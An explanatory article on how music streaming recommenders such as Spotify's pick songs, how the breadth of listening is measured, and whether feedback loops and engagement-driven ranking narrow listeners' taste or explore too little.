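# Music streaming recommendations: do they narrow taste or explore too little?

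## How streaming services choose songs, and the two complaints

Music streaming services such as Spotify and Amazon Music offer far more recordings on demand than anyone could browse, so the services do some of the choosing. They use recommenders, systems that predict which items a user will like and select or rank them accordingly. Recommenders fill the home page, build the personalised playlists and pick the next song when an album ends.

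Critics complain that recommenders feed listeners more of what they already play, leaving their taste narrower than it would otherwise have been. They also complain that recommenders are too cautious and rarely offer anything unfamiliar. People often treat these as one complaint, but only the first is about a change in the listener's taste.

Spotify is a fair example because its engineers publish a lot about their methods and its audience is huge, with 713 million listeners according to its December 2025 announcement, *You're in Control*.

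### One evening on Spotify

Suppose a listener, Marta, opens Spotify on her phone at six in the evening, searches for an album by the Cape Verdean singer Cesária Évora and plays it while she cooks. She saves two of the songs. When the album ends, the app automatically plays other songs, and she skips the third after ten seconds. After dinner she plays Discover Weekly, a playlist personalised for each user, and later she falls asleep to a radio station generated from a single song.

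Streaming services record all of this. In its public explanation of its recommendations, last updated in March 2026, Spotify says it infers a user's taste from what they search for, listen to, skip and save. It also uses approximate location, device, language, age and the accounts a user follows, and it pools behaviour across users to spot trends. The industry calls measured use of this kind (streams, skips, time spent, return visits) engagement. Engagement is only a rough measure of liking. Marta may have skipped a song she loves because it didn't suit the cooking, and the service kept counting the radio station's plays after she fell asleep.

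### From 100 million tracks to a few hundred

In *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*, a talk about Spotify's system, Verma (2025) put the catalogue at more than 100 million tracks and described the traditional way of choosing from it. A first stage, candidate generation, cuts millions of items down to a few hundred. One or more rankers then score those and produce the final list. Some tracks never reach the first stage. In October 2026 Spotify said that it had kept more than 50 million tracks it classed as spam or "slop" out of its recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), though listeners may still be able to find some of them on the service.

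The classic way to find candidates is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of many others. The data form a table with a row for every listener, a column for every song and a mark wherever a listener has played a song, though nearly every cell is empty. If thousands of people who play Évora also play the Malian singer Oumou Sangaré, Sangaré becomes a candidate for Marta, and the system needs no information about how either singer sounds. A common version, matrix factorisation, gives each listener and each song a short list of numbers. The system predicts whether a listener will like a song by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions come close to the recorded plays, and the system then fills in the empty cells with the same calculation.

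Such lists of numbers are called embeddings. A song embedding represents each song as a point in space and places songs that people use together near each other. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) describes one that Spotify built from playlists. The method, word2vec, came from language processing, where it places words near each other if they occur in similar sentences. Spotify treats each playlist as a document and each song as a word. During training, the model predicts a hidden song from the songs on either side of it in a playlist, and each error shifts the numbers a little. Songs that appear in similar company therefore end up close together, as the Beatles' "Yesterday" and John Lennon's "Imagine" do. The version in the paper used more than 850 million playlists, most of them built by users, and described each song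 with 40 numbers. Spotify retrained it every day.

Anderson and colleagues placed each listener in the same space by averaging the points of the songs that person had played. Newer systems instead use a neural network to process the sequence of a user's actions. According to Verma, Spotify computes a new embedding every day for each of more than a billion users, including people who are no longer active each month, and one newer model places tracks, podcast episodes and users in one shared space. Songs near Marta's point are natural candidates to recommend to her.

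How close two songs are in a playlist embedding reflects how other people group songs. A song that nobody has put in a playlist has no position in the embedding, whatever it sounds like. This is one reason services also use facts about the recording itself, such as its genre and release date. Because the search for candidates starts from songs Marta has already played, it tends to find songs near those.

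### Ranking by what she will probably play

The ranker's usual yardstick is predicted engagement. Spotify's home page consists of shelves, each holding music, podcasts or audiobooks, and Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, describe a system, live since March 2025, that balances music and podcasts on it. The page is the set of shelves that maximises

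(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch.

Relevance is the sum of the shelves' predicted scores. Mismatch measures how far the page's mix of content is from the user's target mix, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the mismatch counts. To choose the target mix, a neural network uses the user's past listening, the device, the time of day and the day of the week to estimate how likely the user is to stream something with each possible mix.

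The system records a one if Marta streams anything from any shelf and a zero if she doesn't. A song she soon forgets therefore counts as much as one she will play for twenty years. Feijer and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards short-term engagement and leave long-term satisfaction to future work. Spotify's executives have since told investors that they will prioritise return visits as well as time spent, Axios reported in *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026).

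A ranker chooses between what decision theory calls exploitation and exploration. Exploitation is recommending what the system already predicts the user will like. Exploration is recommending items whose appeal to the user is uncertain, either to find out whether the user likes them or to let a taste develop. If the system explores, Marta will probably skip more songs tonight. Any benefit would come weeks later, when the system has learned something about her that it could not have learned from her old favourites.

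Songs that are new to a listener are easy to confuse with songs the service is unsure she will like. When a singer Marta has followed for ten years releases a single, it is new to her, but Spotify can predict very confidently that she will like it. Spotify may have no basis for predicting whether she will like a progressive rock album she played constantly on vinyl in her teens. So a service can score high on novelty (how much of what it offers is new to the listener) while hardly exploring.

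Spotify's home-page system explores in 1.5% of cases, and the better-performing version of that exploration stays close to the user's known interests. The exploration varies the balance between music and podcasts, so the figure doesn't show how often Spotify recommends a song it is unsure the user will like. In a passage about paid promotion, Spotify says, "We only recommend songs there is a high probability listeners will enjoy." Taken literally, that leaves little room for exploration, but Spotify probably meant to reassure listeners about the effect of paid promotion. Predicted enjoyment is the main consideration in the ranking, but not the only one. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, an artist or label can mark a song as a priority, which raises its chance of appearing in personalised listening sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams.

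### Who picked the song?

Marta searched for the Évora album herself, but Spotify picked nearly everything that played after it. Research on recommenders relies heavily on the distinction between chosen listening, where the user picks the music through search, their library or their own playlists, and programmed listening, where an algorithm or an editor picks it, as on radio and personalised playlists. Spotify's researchers call chosen listening "organic".

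The division between organic and programmed listening is a little imprecise. Anderson and colleagues count a song found by search as organic because the user supplied the query, even though an algorithm ranked the results. They also count playlists made by other users as organic. They count Discover Weekly and curated playlists as programmed, although human editors may have picked the songs on the curated ones.

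That last decision matters for the complaint about narrowing. Spotify employs music editors around the world, and a pop playlist that they compile for everybody takes no account of what Marta played last week. It may be bland, but it can't close in on her. An algorithm that works from her history might. A finding about "programmed" listening therefore mixes two kinds of selection, and only one of them is the kind that critics of personalisation have in mind. (An algorithm may still decide which editorial playlists appear on her home page, so the two kinds of selection overlap in practice.)

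### Where language models come in

Most of these methods predate the large language models behind today's chatbots, but Spotify has since built such models into several features. In Prompted Playlist, which Spotify began testing with paying listeners in New Zealand on 11 December 2025, a user describes a playlist in ordinary words, and the system builds it from that request and the user's entire listening history. Because the user describes the playlist and the system picks the songs, the feature fits neither side of the old division. By September 2026, eligible subscribers could also describe what they wanted to hear next through a feature called Taste Profile, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026).

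Spotify also has a language model write descriptions of its users' tastes. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turns a summary of someone's plays, follows and hides into a short profile, which the company now does for millions of people. The summary includes how much the person explores rather than repeating old favourites. The researchers tested how well different descriptions of a user predicted the tracks the user later played. Their main score, mean reciprocal rank, averages values of 1 when the right track is ranked first, a half when it is second, and so on. The written profile alone scored 0.937, and an embedding learned from behaviour scored 0.956. Combining the two raised the score only slightly, to 0.962, with about 30% of users getting better predictions than from the embedding alone.

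A more radical plan is to have a language model produce the recommendations directly. Many songs share a title, so engineers identify them with semantic IDs, short codes whose parts run from general to specific. *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) gives each song a four-part code with 64 possible values for each part, enough for about 16 million songs. Songs by the same artist or in a similar genre may share the first parts of their codes. In Verma's example, the six-part codes for the pop stars Ariana Grande and Bruno Mars begin with the same two parts. The model recommends a song or an artist by generating its code one part at a time. Because the codes can come from an item's content, the system has some information to use before the item has an audience.

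The older pipeline of embeddings, candidates and rankers still seems to be the right description of how services recommend music. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained on a Spotify catalogue of more than 10 million items. The model beat strong specialised systems, but the tests used stored data and the paper's examples are podcasts and audiobooks. *Hierarchical Tokenization of Multimodal Music Data for Generative Music Retrieval* (Lee, Joyee and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Music, presents a research method that builds codes for songs out of audio, credits, descriptions and consumption patterns. There is no sign yet that Amazon's listeners hear its results. Verma said that Spotify already used a similar approach to recommend the next podcast episode and would use it more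 widely. *AI Product Management at Spotify* (Lindström, Vohra and Corona, 2026) describes a language model built for recommendations that Spotify's product teams can draw on, and a separate, more unified architecture whose future the company had still not decided in November 2026.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularized it in a 2011 book of that title. He was worried about search engines and social media feeds. In one demonstration, friends searched Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. One friend's first page of results linked prominently to news of the uprising, while another's had no such links. Pariser feared that civic debate would suffer if each citizen saw a different world without knowing it.

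In music, a filter bubble is the narrowed range of songs a listener hears because a system selects songs based on past behaviour. The stakes are lower because a narrow musical diet does no obvious damage to public debate, but the mechanism is much the same. Marta's past plays determine the candidate songs, which limit what she hears, and she never sees what the system left out.

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views or tastes like their own, through other people as well as through algorithms. Fan forums and groups of friends who swap playlists can be echo chambers for music. For someone listening alone, "filter bubble" is the better term. Collaborative filtering does depend on people who share Marta's tastes, but she never meets them, and none of them tells her that morna is the only music worth hearing.

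A "rabbit hole" is a sequence of recommendations that leads step by step towards more extreme, intense or specialised content. The worry about rabbit holes comes mainly from video and social media. In music, one might take a listener from radio-friendly rock to the harshest kinds of metal, whereas a bubble would keep them near where they started.

### The two complaints

The first complaint is that recommendations make a person's taste narrower than it would otherwise be. This is difficult to establish mainly because it requires comparing Marta's taste after some years with the recommender to what it would have been after the same years without it. Finding that she listens more narrowly than she did five years ago isn't enough, because her taste might have narrowed anyway. Finding that she listens more narrowly than her neighbour isn't enough either.

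The second complaint is that recommendations offer too little that is unfamiliar. It concerns what the service offers, so it could be true on Marta's first evening, before her taste has had time to change. Under-exploration sets a demanding standard for "too little", which is less exploration than would serve the listener best over the long run. By that standard, a service can give Marta all the novelty she would put up with tonight and still offer too little, if a few more skipped songs would have led her to music she'd have loved for years.

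Both complaints can be true at once. Suppose Marta used to play fado and heavy metal as well as morna. Her programmed evenings bring her only more morna, by singers she already knows, and she gradually stops playing the fado and metal. Each problem can also make the other worse. In Spotify's own research, Feijer and colleagues give the narrowing of users' interests, and the harm it can do to discovery, as a reason for balancing the home page.

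A service can explore too little without narrowing anyone's taste. For example, a man left to himself might play the same forty albums for the rest of his life. If the recommender adds some similar albums, he listens a little more widely than he would have, so it hasn't narrowed his taste. But neither he nor the service will ever find out whether he would have loved something very different, such as gamelan.

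A recommender could also narrow someone's taste while offering her plenty of unfamiliar music, which is an odder case but a plausible one. For example, it might play her a wide range of music for months, including one bluegrass record, and a year later she listens to almost nothing but bluegrass. Without the recommender, she would have kept her old mixture. Her taste is narrower because of the variety she was offered, although she may well be happier.

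Other cases depend on whether one counts new tracks, artists or styles. A techno fan who gets thirty techno tracks a week by producers he has never heard of is hearing new tracks and artists, but no new styles.

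## How the breadth of someone's listening is measured

Whether that techno fan counts as a broad listener depends on how a researcher measures breadth. Park, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Musical Diversity via Online Social Media*, divide breadth into variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of genres a person plays, balance is how evenly the plays are spread across those genres, and disparity is how different the genres are from each other. A count of genres captures only variety, so someone who plays 99 metal songs for every fado song gets the same score as someone who plays the two equally.

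### Entropy and the Gini coefficient

Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, combines variety and balance. If pᵢ is the share of a person's plays that go to genre i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the genres the person plays. Someone who plays a single genre gets 0. Someone who divides their plays evenly among n genres gets ln n, the highest value possible with n genres, which is 0.69 for two genres and 1.39 for four. Raising e to the power H turns these values into an effective number of genres, which is easier to picture. The half-and-half listener has an effective number of 2, and the 99-to-1 listener has about 1.06.

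The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures how unequal incomes are. For music it measures how unequally a person's plays fall across songs, artists or genres. If there are d items and wᵢ is the number of plays of item i, with an average of w̄ plays per item, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄).

The Gini coefficient adds up the differences in play counts between all pairs of items and scales the total. It is 0 when every item gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 when one item out of many gets all the plays. So a high Gini coefficient normally means narrow listening, unlike high entropy, which means broad listening.

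The Gini depends heavily on which items are on the list. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates shoppers and music listeners who follow some of a recommender's suggestions, and calculates each person's Gini over only the items that person has consumed. Someone who plays one song over and over then gets 0, the same as someone who divides their plays evenly among five hundred songs. If the list instead had ten genres on it, including any the person never plays, someone who played only one genre would get 0.9.

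A falling Gini can also be mistaken for discovery. With one of the recommenders in the simulation, the music listeners' Gini fell because they spread their plays more evenly over what they already knew, though they found hardly anything new.

### The generalist-specialist score

Entropy and the Gini coefficient both ignore disparity. As Park and colleagues point out, entropy treats a mix of three styles of metal the same as a mix of classical, death metal and salsa. The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, accounts for disparity by using an embedding. Waller and Anderson (2019) devised it in *Generalists and Specialists* to study activity on the discussion site Reddit and the programming site GitHub, and Anderson and colleagues then applied it to songs on Spotify.

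Let sᵢ be the vector for song i, wᵢ its number of plays, and m the listener's centre, which is the play-weighted average of those vectors. The score is the play-weighted average of the cosine similarity between each song and that centre:

GS = Σᵢ wᵢ cos(sᵢ, m) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high GS-score therefore means narrow listening (a "specialist") and a low one means broad listening (a "generalist"). This is easy to get backwards, as the introduction to Waller and Anderson's own paper does at one point.

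Suppose Marta plays only two songs in a month, a morna and a death metal track, and their embedding vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. If she plays them equally often, her centre is (0.5, 0.5), which is at 45 degrees to both. Her GS-score is the cosine of that angle, 0.71, and her entropy is 0.69. If she plays the morna nine times for every play of the metal track, her centre moves to (0.9, 0.1). The morna's similarity to the centre is then 0.994 and the metal track's is 0.110, so her GS-score, the average weighted by plays, rises to 0.91. Her entropy falls to 0.33, and both changes indicate that her listening has narrowed.

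Marta might replace the metal track with a coladeira, a livelier Cape Verdean style that Évora also sang. If its cosine similarity to the morna is 0.95 and she plays both tracks equally, her GS-score is 0.99, close to the maximum. Her entropy remains 0.69 because she still divides her plays evenly between two genres.

| What Marta plays | Entropy | Gini (songs played) | GS-score |
|---|---|---|---|
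| Morna and death metal, equally | 0.69 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Morna and death metal, nine to one | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Morna and coladeira, equally | 0.69 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Morna only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The measures rank the middle two rows differently. Marta's listening is narrower by entropy when she plays mostly morna with a little death metal, but narrower by GS-score when she alternates between two kinds of Cape Verdean song. The GS-score ranking is surely more sensible.

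If all the vectors have length 1, the square of the GS-score equals the average similarity between two plays picked at random. In the first row that average is 0.5, because the two picks are the same song half the time and unrelated songs the other half. It follows that n unrelated songs, played equally, give a score of 1/√n. Spotify's heavier users cluster roughly around 0.5, the score that four unrelated songs played equally would give.

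Waller and Anderson checked the score against human judgement with an online quiz in which 144 people compared pairs of Reddit users and picked the more specialised one. The further apart two users' scores were, the more often people agreed with the score, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports the formula, but only for Reddit communities, and for music the score can be only as accurate as the song embedding. If many people put techno and metal on the same gym playlists, Spotify's embedding may place the two closer together than a musicologist would.

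The measures usually agree. Among Spotify listeners, Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the GS-score and entropy over genres, which is negative as expected because the two scales run in opposite directions. The correlation with the Gini coefficient was −0.60, which is odd because a high Gini, like a high GS-score, normally means narrow listening. They may have reversed the Gini scale, or they may have included only the genres each listener had played, in which case briefly trying ten extra genres raises the Gini. They expected that entropy or the Gini would have led to similar conclusions. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) uses entropy to study listeners on the French streaming service Deezer, and likewise predicts similar results with the GS-score.

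### One person's listening and everyone's

The measures so far describe individual diversity, which is how varied one person's listening is. Aggregate diversity is how varied the combined listening of all users is, and the two can move in opposite directions. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues illustrate this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* with four users and four pieces of content, A, B, C and D. At first each user plays a different one. Then a recommender gets all four users to play A and B, and nobody plays C or D any more. Each person's entropy rises from 0 to 0.69, while the entropy of everyone's plays combined falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

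Personalisation can do the reverse by giving each person a narrow diet that differs from everyone else's, which is roughly what Holtz and colleagues found when they experimented with podcast recommendations. They measured how unlike each other the listeners were with a quantity called intragroup diversity:

ID = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 − cos(vⱼ, v̄)]².

Here n is the number of people who played anything, vⱼ lists the share of person j's plays that went to each category, and v̄ is the average of those lists. If A, B, C and D are separate categories, intragroup diversity is 0.25 when each of the four users plays a different one, and falls to 0 when all four play A and B.

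Intragroup diversity isn't quite the same as the variety of the users' combined listening either. If all four users played A, B, C and D equally, the combined entropy would again be at its maximum of 1.39, but intragroup diversity would still be 0 because their listening would be identical.

Countries can rank differently on the diversity of their listeners as a group and on the breadth of each person's listening. Lee, Jacoby and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, studied 2.5 million Deezer users in France, Germany and Brazil. They took samples of 1,000 streams from each local area and calculated the effective number of songs. The average was 962 in Germany, 936 in France and 886 in Brazil, so Brazilians overlapped most in what they played. They measured individual breadth with a GS-score, flipped and rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On that measure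 Brazil was slightly higher, at 39.5, than Germany at 39.1 and France at 39.0.

The complaint about narrowing concerns individual diversity. Evidence that streaming concentrates plays on a few hits, or spreads them over more artists, matters a great deal to musicians, but it doesn't show whether Marta's taste has narrowed.

### Novelty, diversity and popularity

Novelty can be high when diversity is low, as it is for the techno fan. A woman who has spent twenty years replaying the same opera, reggae and punk records has diverse listening but no novelty. Popularity is how many other people play the music. Someone could listen to pop, country, salsa and K-pop and still play only songs in the charts.

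*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) measured repetition and popularity separately for about 8,600 Deezer subscribers. Its measure of repetition is the number of different songs a person played divided by their total number of plays, so it equals 1 if they never repeat a song and falls towards 0 as they repeat more. Among people who listened equally often, those who chose nearly all their own music repeated songs most. Anderson and colleagues found that the music people choose themselves is broader on the GS-score. Both findings can be true if people replay a small collection of very different songs. *Follow the guides* also examined French radio stations, which usually repeated songs more than the subscribers did but often played more songs by less popular artists.

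The complaint that an app plays only hits is different from the complaint that it repeats the same songs, and checking each one requires a different measure.

### How volume, time and scale can reverse a finding

The amount a person listens affects most of these measures. Suppose someone's taste is exactly half fado and half metal, which should give an entropy of 0.69. A single play always gives 0. Two random plays give 0 half the time and 0.69 the other half, or 0.35 on average. The figure settles near the true value only with many plays. The GS-score has the same bias, because a single play always scores 1, the narrowest possible. This bias matters whenever a study compares a person's many chosen plays with far fewer programmed ones.

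News recommendation provides a real case. In the data behind *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), entropy over news categories was 0.84 for the articles recommended to readers and 0.54 for the ones they clicked. Readers do choose selectively, but part of the gap in diversity arose simply because each reader had far fewer clicks than recommendations. (The example also shows why it matters whether a study measures what a service offers or what people take up.)

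In the music data used by *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020), diversity rises steeply with the volume of listening and levels off at a volume of about 250. The repetition ratio of Villermet and colleagues, on which a lower score means more repetition, tends to fall as listening grows. Someone with a library of 200 songs can score up to 0.8 after 250 plays but no more than 0.2 after 1,000. A heavy listener therefore tends to look broad on the first measure and repetitive on the second. To account for volume, Lee and colleagues drew 100 streams from each Deezer user. For comparisons over time, Anderson and colleagues ranked each Spotify listener only against others who had played about as much.

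People who play nothing also complicate the measurement, because their entropy counts as 0. In the podcast experiment, Holtz and colleagues found that average entropy was 21% higher with personalised recommendations when they included everyone, but 11.5% lower when they included only people who had played a podcast. Personalisation led more people to try podcasts, which raised their entropy above 0, but those who listened played a narrower range.

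The length of the period can also reverse a comparison. A listener who plays only one genre each month, never the same one twice, has an entropy of 0 when measured monthly and 2.48 when measured over the year. A listener who plays the same two genres in equal amounts all year has an entropy of 0.69 either way. Anderson and colleagues use 28-day periods, and listeners' GS-scores in one period have a correlation of 0.72 with their scores in the next. Some of the difference between periods is noise, so a study that picks out unusually narrow listeners will tend to find them a little broader in the next period, even if their habits haven't changed.

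In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, whether recommendations appear to narrow listening depends on whether one compares listeners at the end or follows them over time. After two simulated years, music listeners who relied more on the recommender had a lower Gini, which suggests that recommendations broaden listening. But the Gini rose over time at every level of reliance, including none, which suggests narrowing. Something other than following recommendations must therefore explain at least part of the rise. It may partly reflect longer histories, which give favourites more time to accumulate more plays than the rest.

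Measured breadth also depends on whether a study counts songs, artists or genres. Suppose a listener plays ten songs equally often, by five artists from five genres, then switches to forty techno songs by twenty artists. Entropy rises from 2.30 to 3.69 over songs and from 1.61 to 3.00 over artists, but falls from 1.61 to 0 over genres. Labels that split techno into its many subgenres would make that fall smaller or even reverse it.

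Changing the measure doesn't always reverse the result. Lee and colleagues found that people in bigger towns differed more from each other in what they played, whether the study counted songs, artists or genres. But the ranking of recommenders can depend on the measure. In tests on Spotify data, the system presented in *DPE-Rec* (2026) spread its recommendations more evenly across clusters of similar items than a competing system called DDBC, but DDBC recommended more of the catalogue.

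## Why a recommender that learns from its own choices can favour the familiar

Much of what a streaming service records about Marta is how she responds to songs it picked for her. Unless she searches for something herself, she can play, skip or save only what the app shows her. Her responses then help train the next version of the model, which picks her next songs, a cycle engineers call a feedback loop.

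Suppose Marta likes morna and fado equally and plays through eight out of ten songs of either kind. In her first week she happens to play three mornas and two fados. A crude recommender that offers whichever style has more plays would then offer her ten mornas. She plays eight of them, which makes the count 11 to 2. After ten more mornas it is 19 to 2. Morna now makes up 90% of her recorded plays, though she still likes both styles equally.

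A better recommender would divide her plays by the number of songs of each style it had offered. It would correctly calculate that she plays 80% of the mornas, but it would have no figure for fado because it had never offered her any. Statistical corrections can therefore deal with a misleading count like 19 to 2, but they can't supply evidence about fado. The service gets that evidence only if it plays her some fado or she finds it herself.

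The loop also affects how engineers test new systems. A common test hides part of the stored records and checks which system predicts the hidden part best. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that this favours systems similar to the one that was running when the records built up. Its example is MovieLens, a film site whose public data researchers often use to compare methods. The site uses collaborative filtering, so collaborative filtering will probably do well on those data. Similarly, a system that recommends gamelan to Marta gets no credit in such a test, even if she would have loved it, because her records contain no gamelan.

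Listeners' own habits also favour the familiar. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports an experiment on how algorithms and social cues affect engagement with novel content, in which participants in every group preferred redundant, less diverse content. A system that learned from such people would favour the familiar even without a loop. The loop's added effect is hard to isolate because real records don't show what each person would have enjoyed most.

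### Simulating the loop

Chaney and colleagues got round this by simulating users whose preferences they set themselves. Each simulated community has 100 users. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user consumes one item. A user's enjoyment of an item, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on how well the item's attributes match the user's preferences across 20 dimensions. Users can judge 98% of that enjoyment, on average, before they choose.

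They also favour items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplies an item's apparent value by n^−0.8, where n is its position, and the user picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place keeps 16% of its apparent value, so that value must be more than six times the top item's for the user to pick it.

The researchers compared six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity, one matches items' attributes to the user (content filtering), one uses matrix factorisation, and one uses what the user's social contacts have consumed. The other two, included for comparison, are a random recommender and an ideal one with access to each user's true enjoyment.

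In one version of the simulation, users see only new items for 50 rounds, the recommenders train once, and the simulation runs for 50 more rounds. In the other, the recommenders start after ten rounds and retrain in each of the remaining 90 on all the data so far. Recommendations repeatedly affect the training data only in the second version, so comparing the two shows the effect of this feedback loop.

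Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users become by pairing each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number at least one has consumed. If two users have each consumed 50 items and share ten of them, the index is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar preferences ought to share some items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same users would have had with ideal recommendations.

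When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal did, and this extra similarity kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. The same thing happened when the researchers paired users at random, with popularity ranking having the biggest effect and content filtering the smallest.

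The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal generally overlapped most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual preferences may fare worst, because a model that describes each person with a few numbers captures their tastes poorly.

All of this concerns how alike users are, while the complaint about narrowing is about the breadth of each person's listening. Every simulated user consumes one item per round and never repeats one, so after 100 rounds each has consumed 100 different items. The researchers conclude that retraining without regard to the loop will "encourage users to consume a more narrow range of items", but two people would count as highly homogenised even if they had both listened to the same 100 very different records.

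Some of the assumptions also fit music badly. The simulated listeners' preferences never change, so the simulation can show their behaviour drifting away from their tastes but not the tastes themselves narrowing. The listeners also never play anything twice. The researchers chose that rule as the simplest way to represent enjoyment that falls with repetition, and they say a gradual decline would give similar results. But real people often replay songs, and may well like a song better on the fifth hearing than on the first.

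*T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommenders, reimplements the simulation and again compares training once with training repeatedly. The newer music simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues suggested narrowing or broadening depending on the comparison, so it does not simply confirm the earlier result.

### Enjoyment that rises and then falls

*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises a mathematical model in which tastes do change. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, wrote the summary and published the model in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He told Dolan (2026) that Spotify had found him songs he loved and then kept recommending them until he couldn't stand them any more (*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*). He wondered why a company with every reason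 to keep him happy would do that.

The model builds on the economic idea of consumption capital, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy set out in 1988. Past exposure to something like opera raises a person's future enjoyment of it. In their version more exposure always helps, but Knight assumes that it helps only until the music goes stale, so enjoyment plotted against exposure forms an upside-down U. Marta's first death metal album might sound like noise to her. By the tenth she can tell the bands apart and has favourites, and by the three-hundredth she is tired of the genre.

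A curator, either an algorithm or a person, chooses what the listener hears and tries to maximise engagement. Engagement depends on both how good the music is and how familiar the listener is with the style, but the curator sees only the engagement. If Marta skips a song, it may be bad, or she may not have heard enough of that kind of music yet. If she plays it to the end, it may be excellent, or she may just find it easy to follow because she knows the style.

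Knight studies two ways a curator can go wrong. A short-sighted curator models familiarity correctly but doesn't look far enough ahead. A mistaken curator treats engagement as a measure of fixed quality and ignores how its own past choices produced the familiarity.

### The short-sighted curator

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Knight. A familiar style gives Marta 0.6 units of enjoyment per play. A new style gives her only 0.3 on the first play, but her enjoyment of it rises by 0.1 with each further play until it levels off at 0.8.

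| Number of plays | Total from the familiar style | Total from the new style |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 14.5 |

Marta gets 0.6 units less in total from her first three plays of the new style than she would from the familiar one. The fourth play matches the familiar style, and each play from the sixth onwards gives her 0.2 more. A curator that looks only four plays ahead will reject the new style even if it predicts all four plays perfectly. If she hears the new style once a week, its total doesn't overtake the familiar style's until the eighth week, so a one-month trial would wrongly favour the familiar style.

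Discounting, which means counting later enjoyment for less than enjoyment now, can also make a curator short-sighted. With these figures and no end date, the new style is the better choice only if the curator values each play at more than about 83% of the play before it.

The example leaves out boredom, which would strengthen the case for the new style. If the familiar style lost 0.02 with every play, the new one would overtake it at the seventh play instead of the eighth.

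Economists call a short-sighted decision-maker myopic. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, model an extreme case, a recommender that maximises only the quality of the next recommendation, and compare it with a forward-looking one that balances exploration and exploitation. Spotify's home-page system is fairly close to the extreme case, since it counts any stream as a success and takes no account of what happens afterwards. (It does explore a little, as noted above.)

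Knight means something less extreme. Companies usually decide whether to adopt a change by running an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of the service. Knight says these tests generally run for weeks or months, whereas people learn to appreciate a genre over years or decades. A three-month test would therefore measure the drawbacks of playing unfamiliar music but miss the benefit.

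Spotify has looked for ways round the problem. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports that the company's researchers have tried to predict, from a listener's early behaviour, whether they will keep up with a newly discovered podcast for two months. Two months is much better than a single evening, but whether it is long enough depends on how long people take to appreciate something new. It might be enough if they need a dozen hearings to warm to a new style, but no company is going to run a test that lasts ten years. Knight's argument is much stronger for whole genres than for, say, an unfamiliar singer in a style that Marta already likes.

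### The mistaken curator

A curator that mistakenly assumes tastes are fixed can choose wrongly however far ahead it plans. In the example, it plays the new style once, records 0.3 and treats that as the value of every later play. Over any number of plays, 0.3 per play is worse than the familiar style's 0.6. Only a longer trial would help. After eight plays the new style averages 0.61, which beats the familiar style even if the curator never allows for changing tastes.

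But the curator has no reason to run a longer trial. Dolan reports a mathematical proof that the rate at which it tries something new instead of a known favourite eventually falls to zero. In Knight's model, there is always more to learn, because what the listener enjoys keeps shifting in response to what the curator plays. If tastes were fixed, it would be reasonable to stop exploring, since trying something new means passing up a known favourite, and after enough plays there would be nothing left to learn.

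Economists call the result a self-confirming equilibrium. The curator's predictions match all the data it collects, but its own choices determine what it collects. Its measured accuracy can be close to perfect for the songs it plays, while its predictions about fado or gamelan may be badly wrong. Because it never plays either, it never collects the evidence that would reveal the error.

Boredom creates a subtler version of the trap. In another made-up example, Marta enjoys her favourite style less the more she hears it. Her enjoyment is 1 − 0.5s per play, where s is the style's share of her recent plays. A duller style always gives her 0.6. When the favourite makes up 40% of her listening, it gives her 0.8 per play, so the curator plays it more often. Once its share reaches 80%, both styles give her 0.6 and the curator has no reason to change the mix. Its predictions for both styles are exactly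 right, but Marta's average enjoyment has fallen from 0.68 per play, when the favourite's share was 40%, to 0.6.

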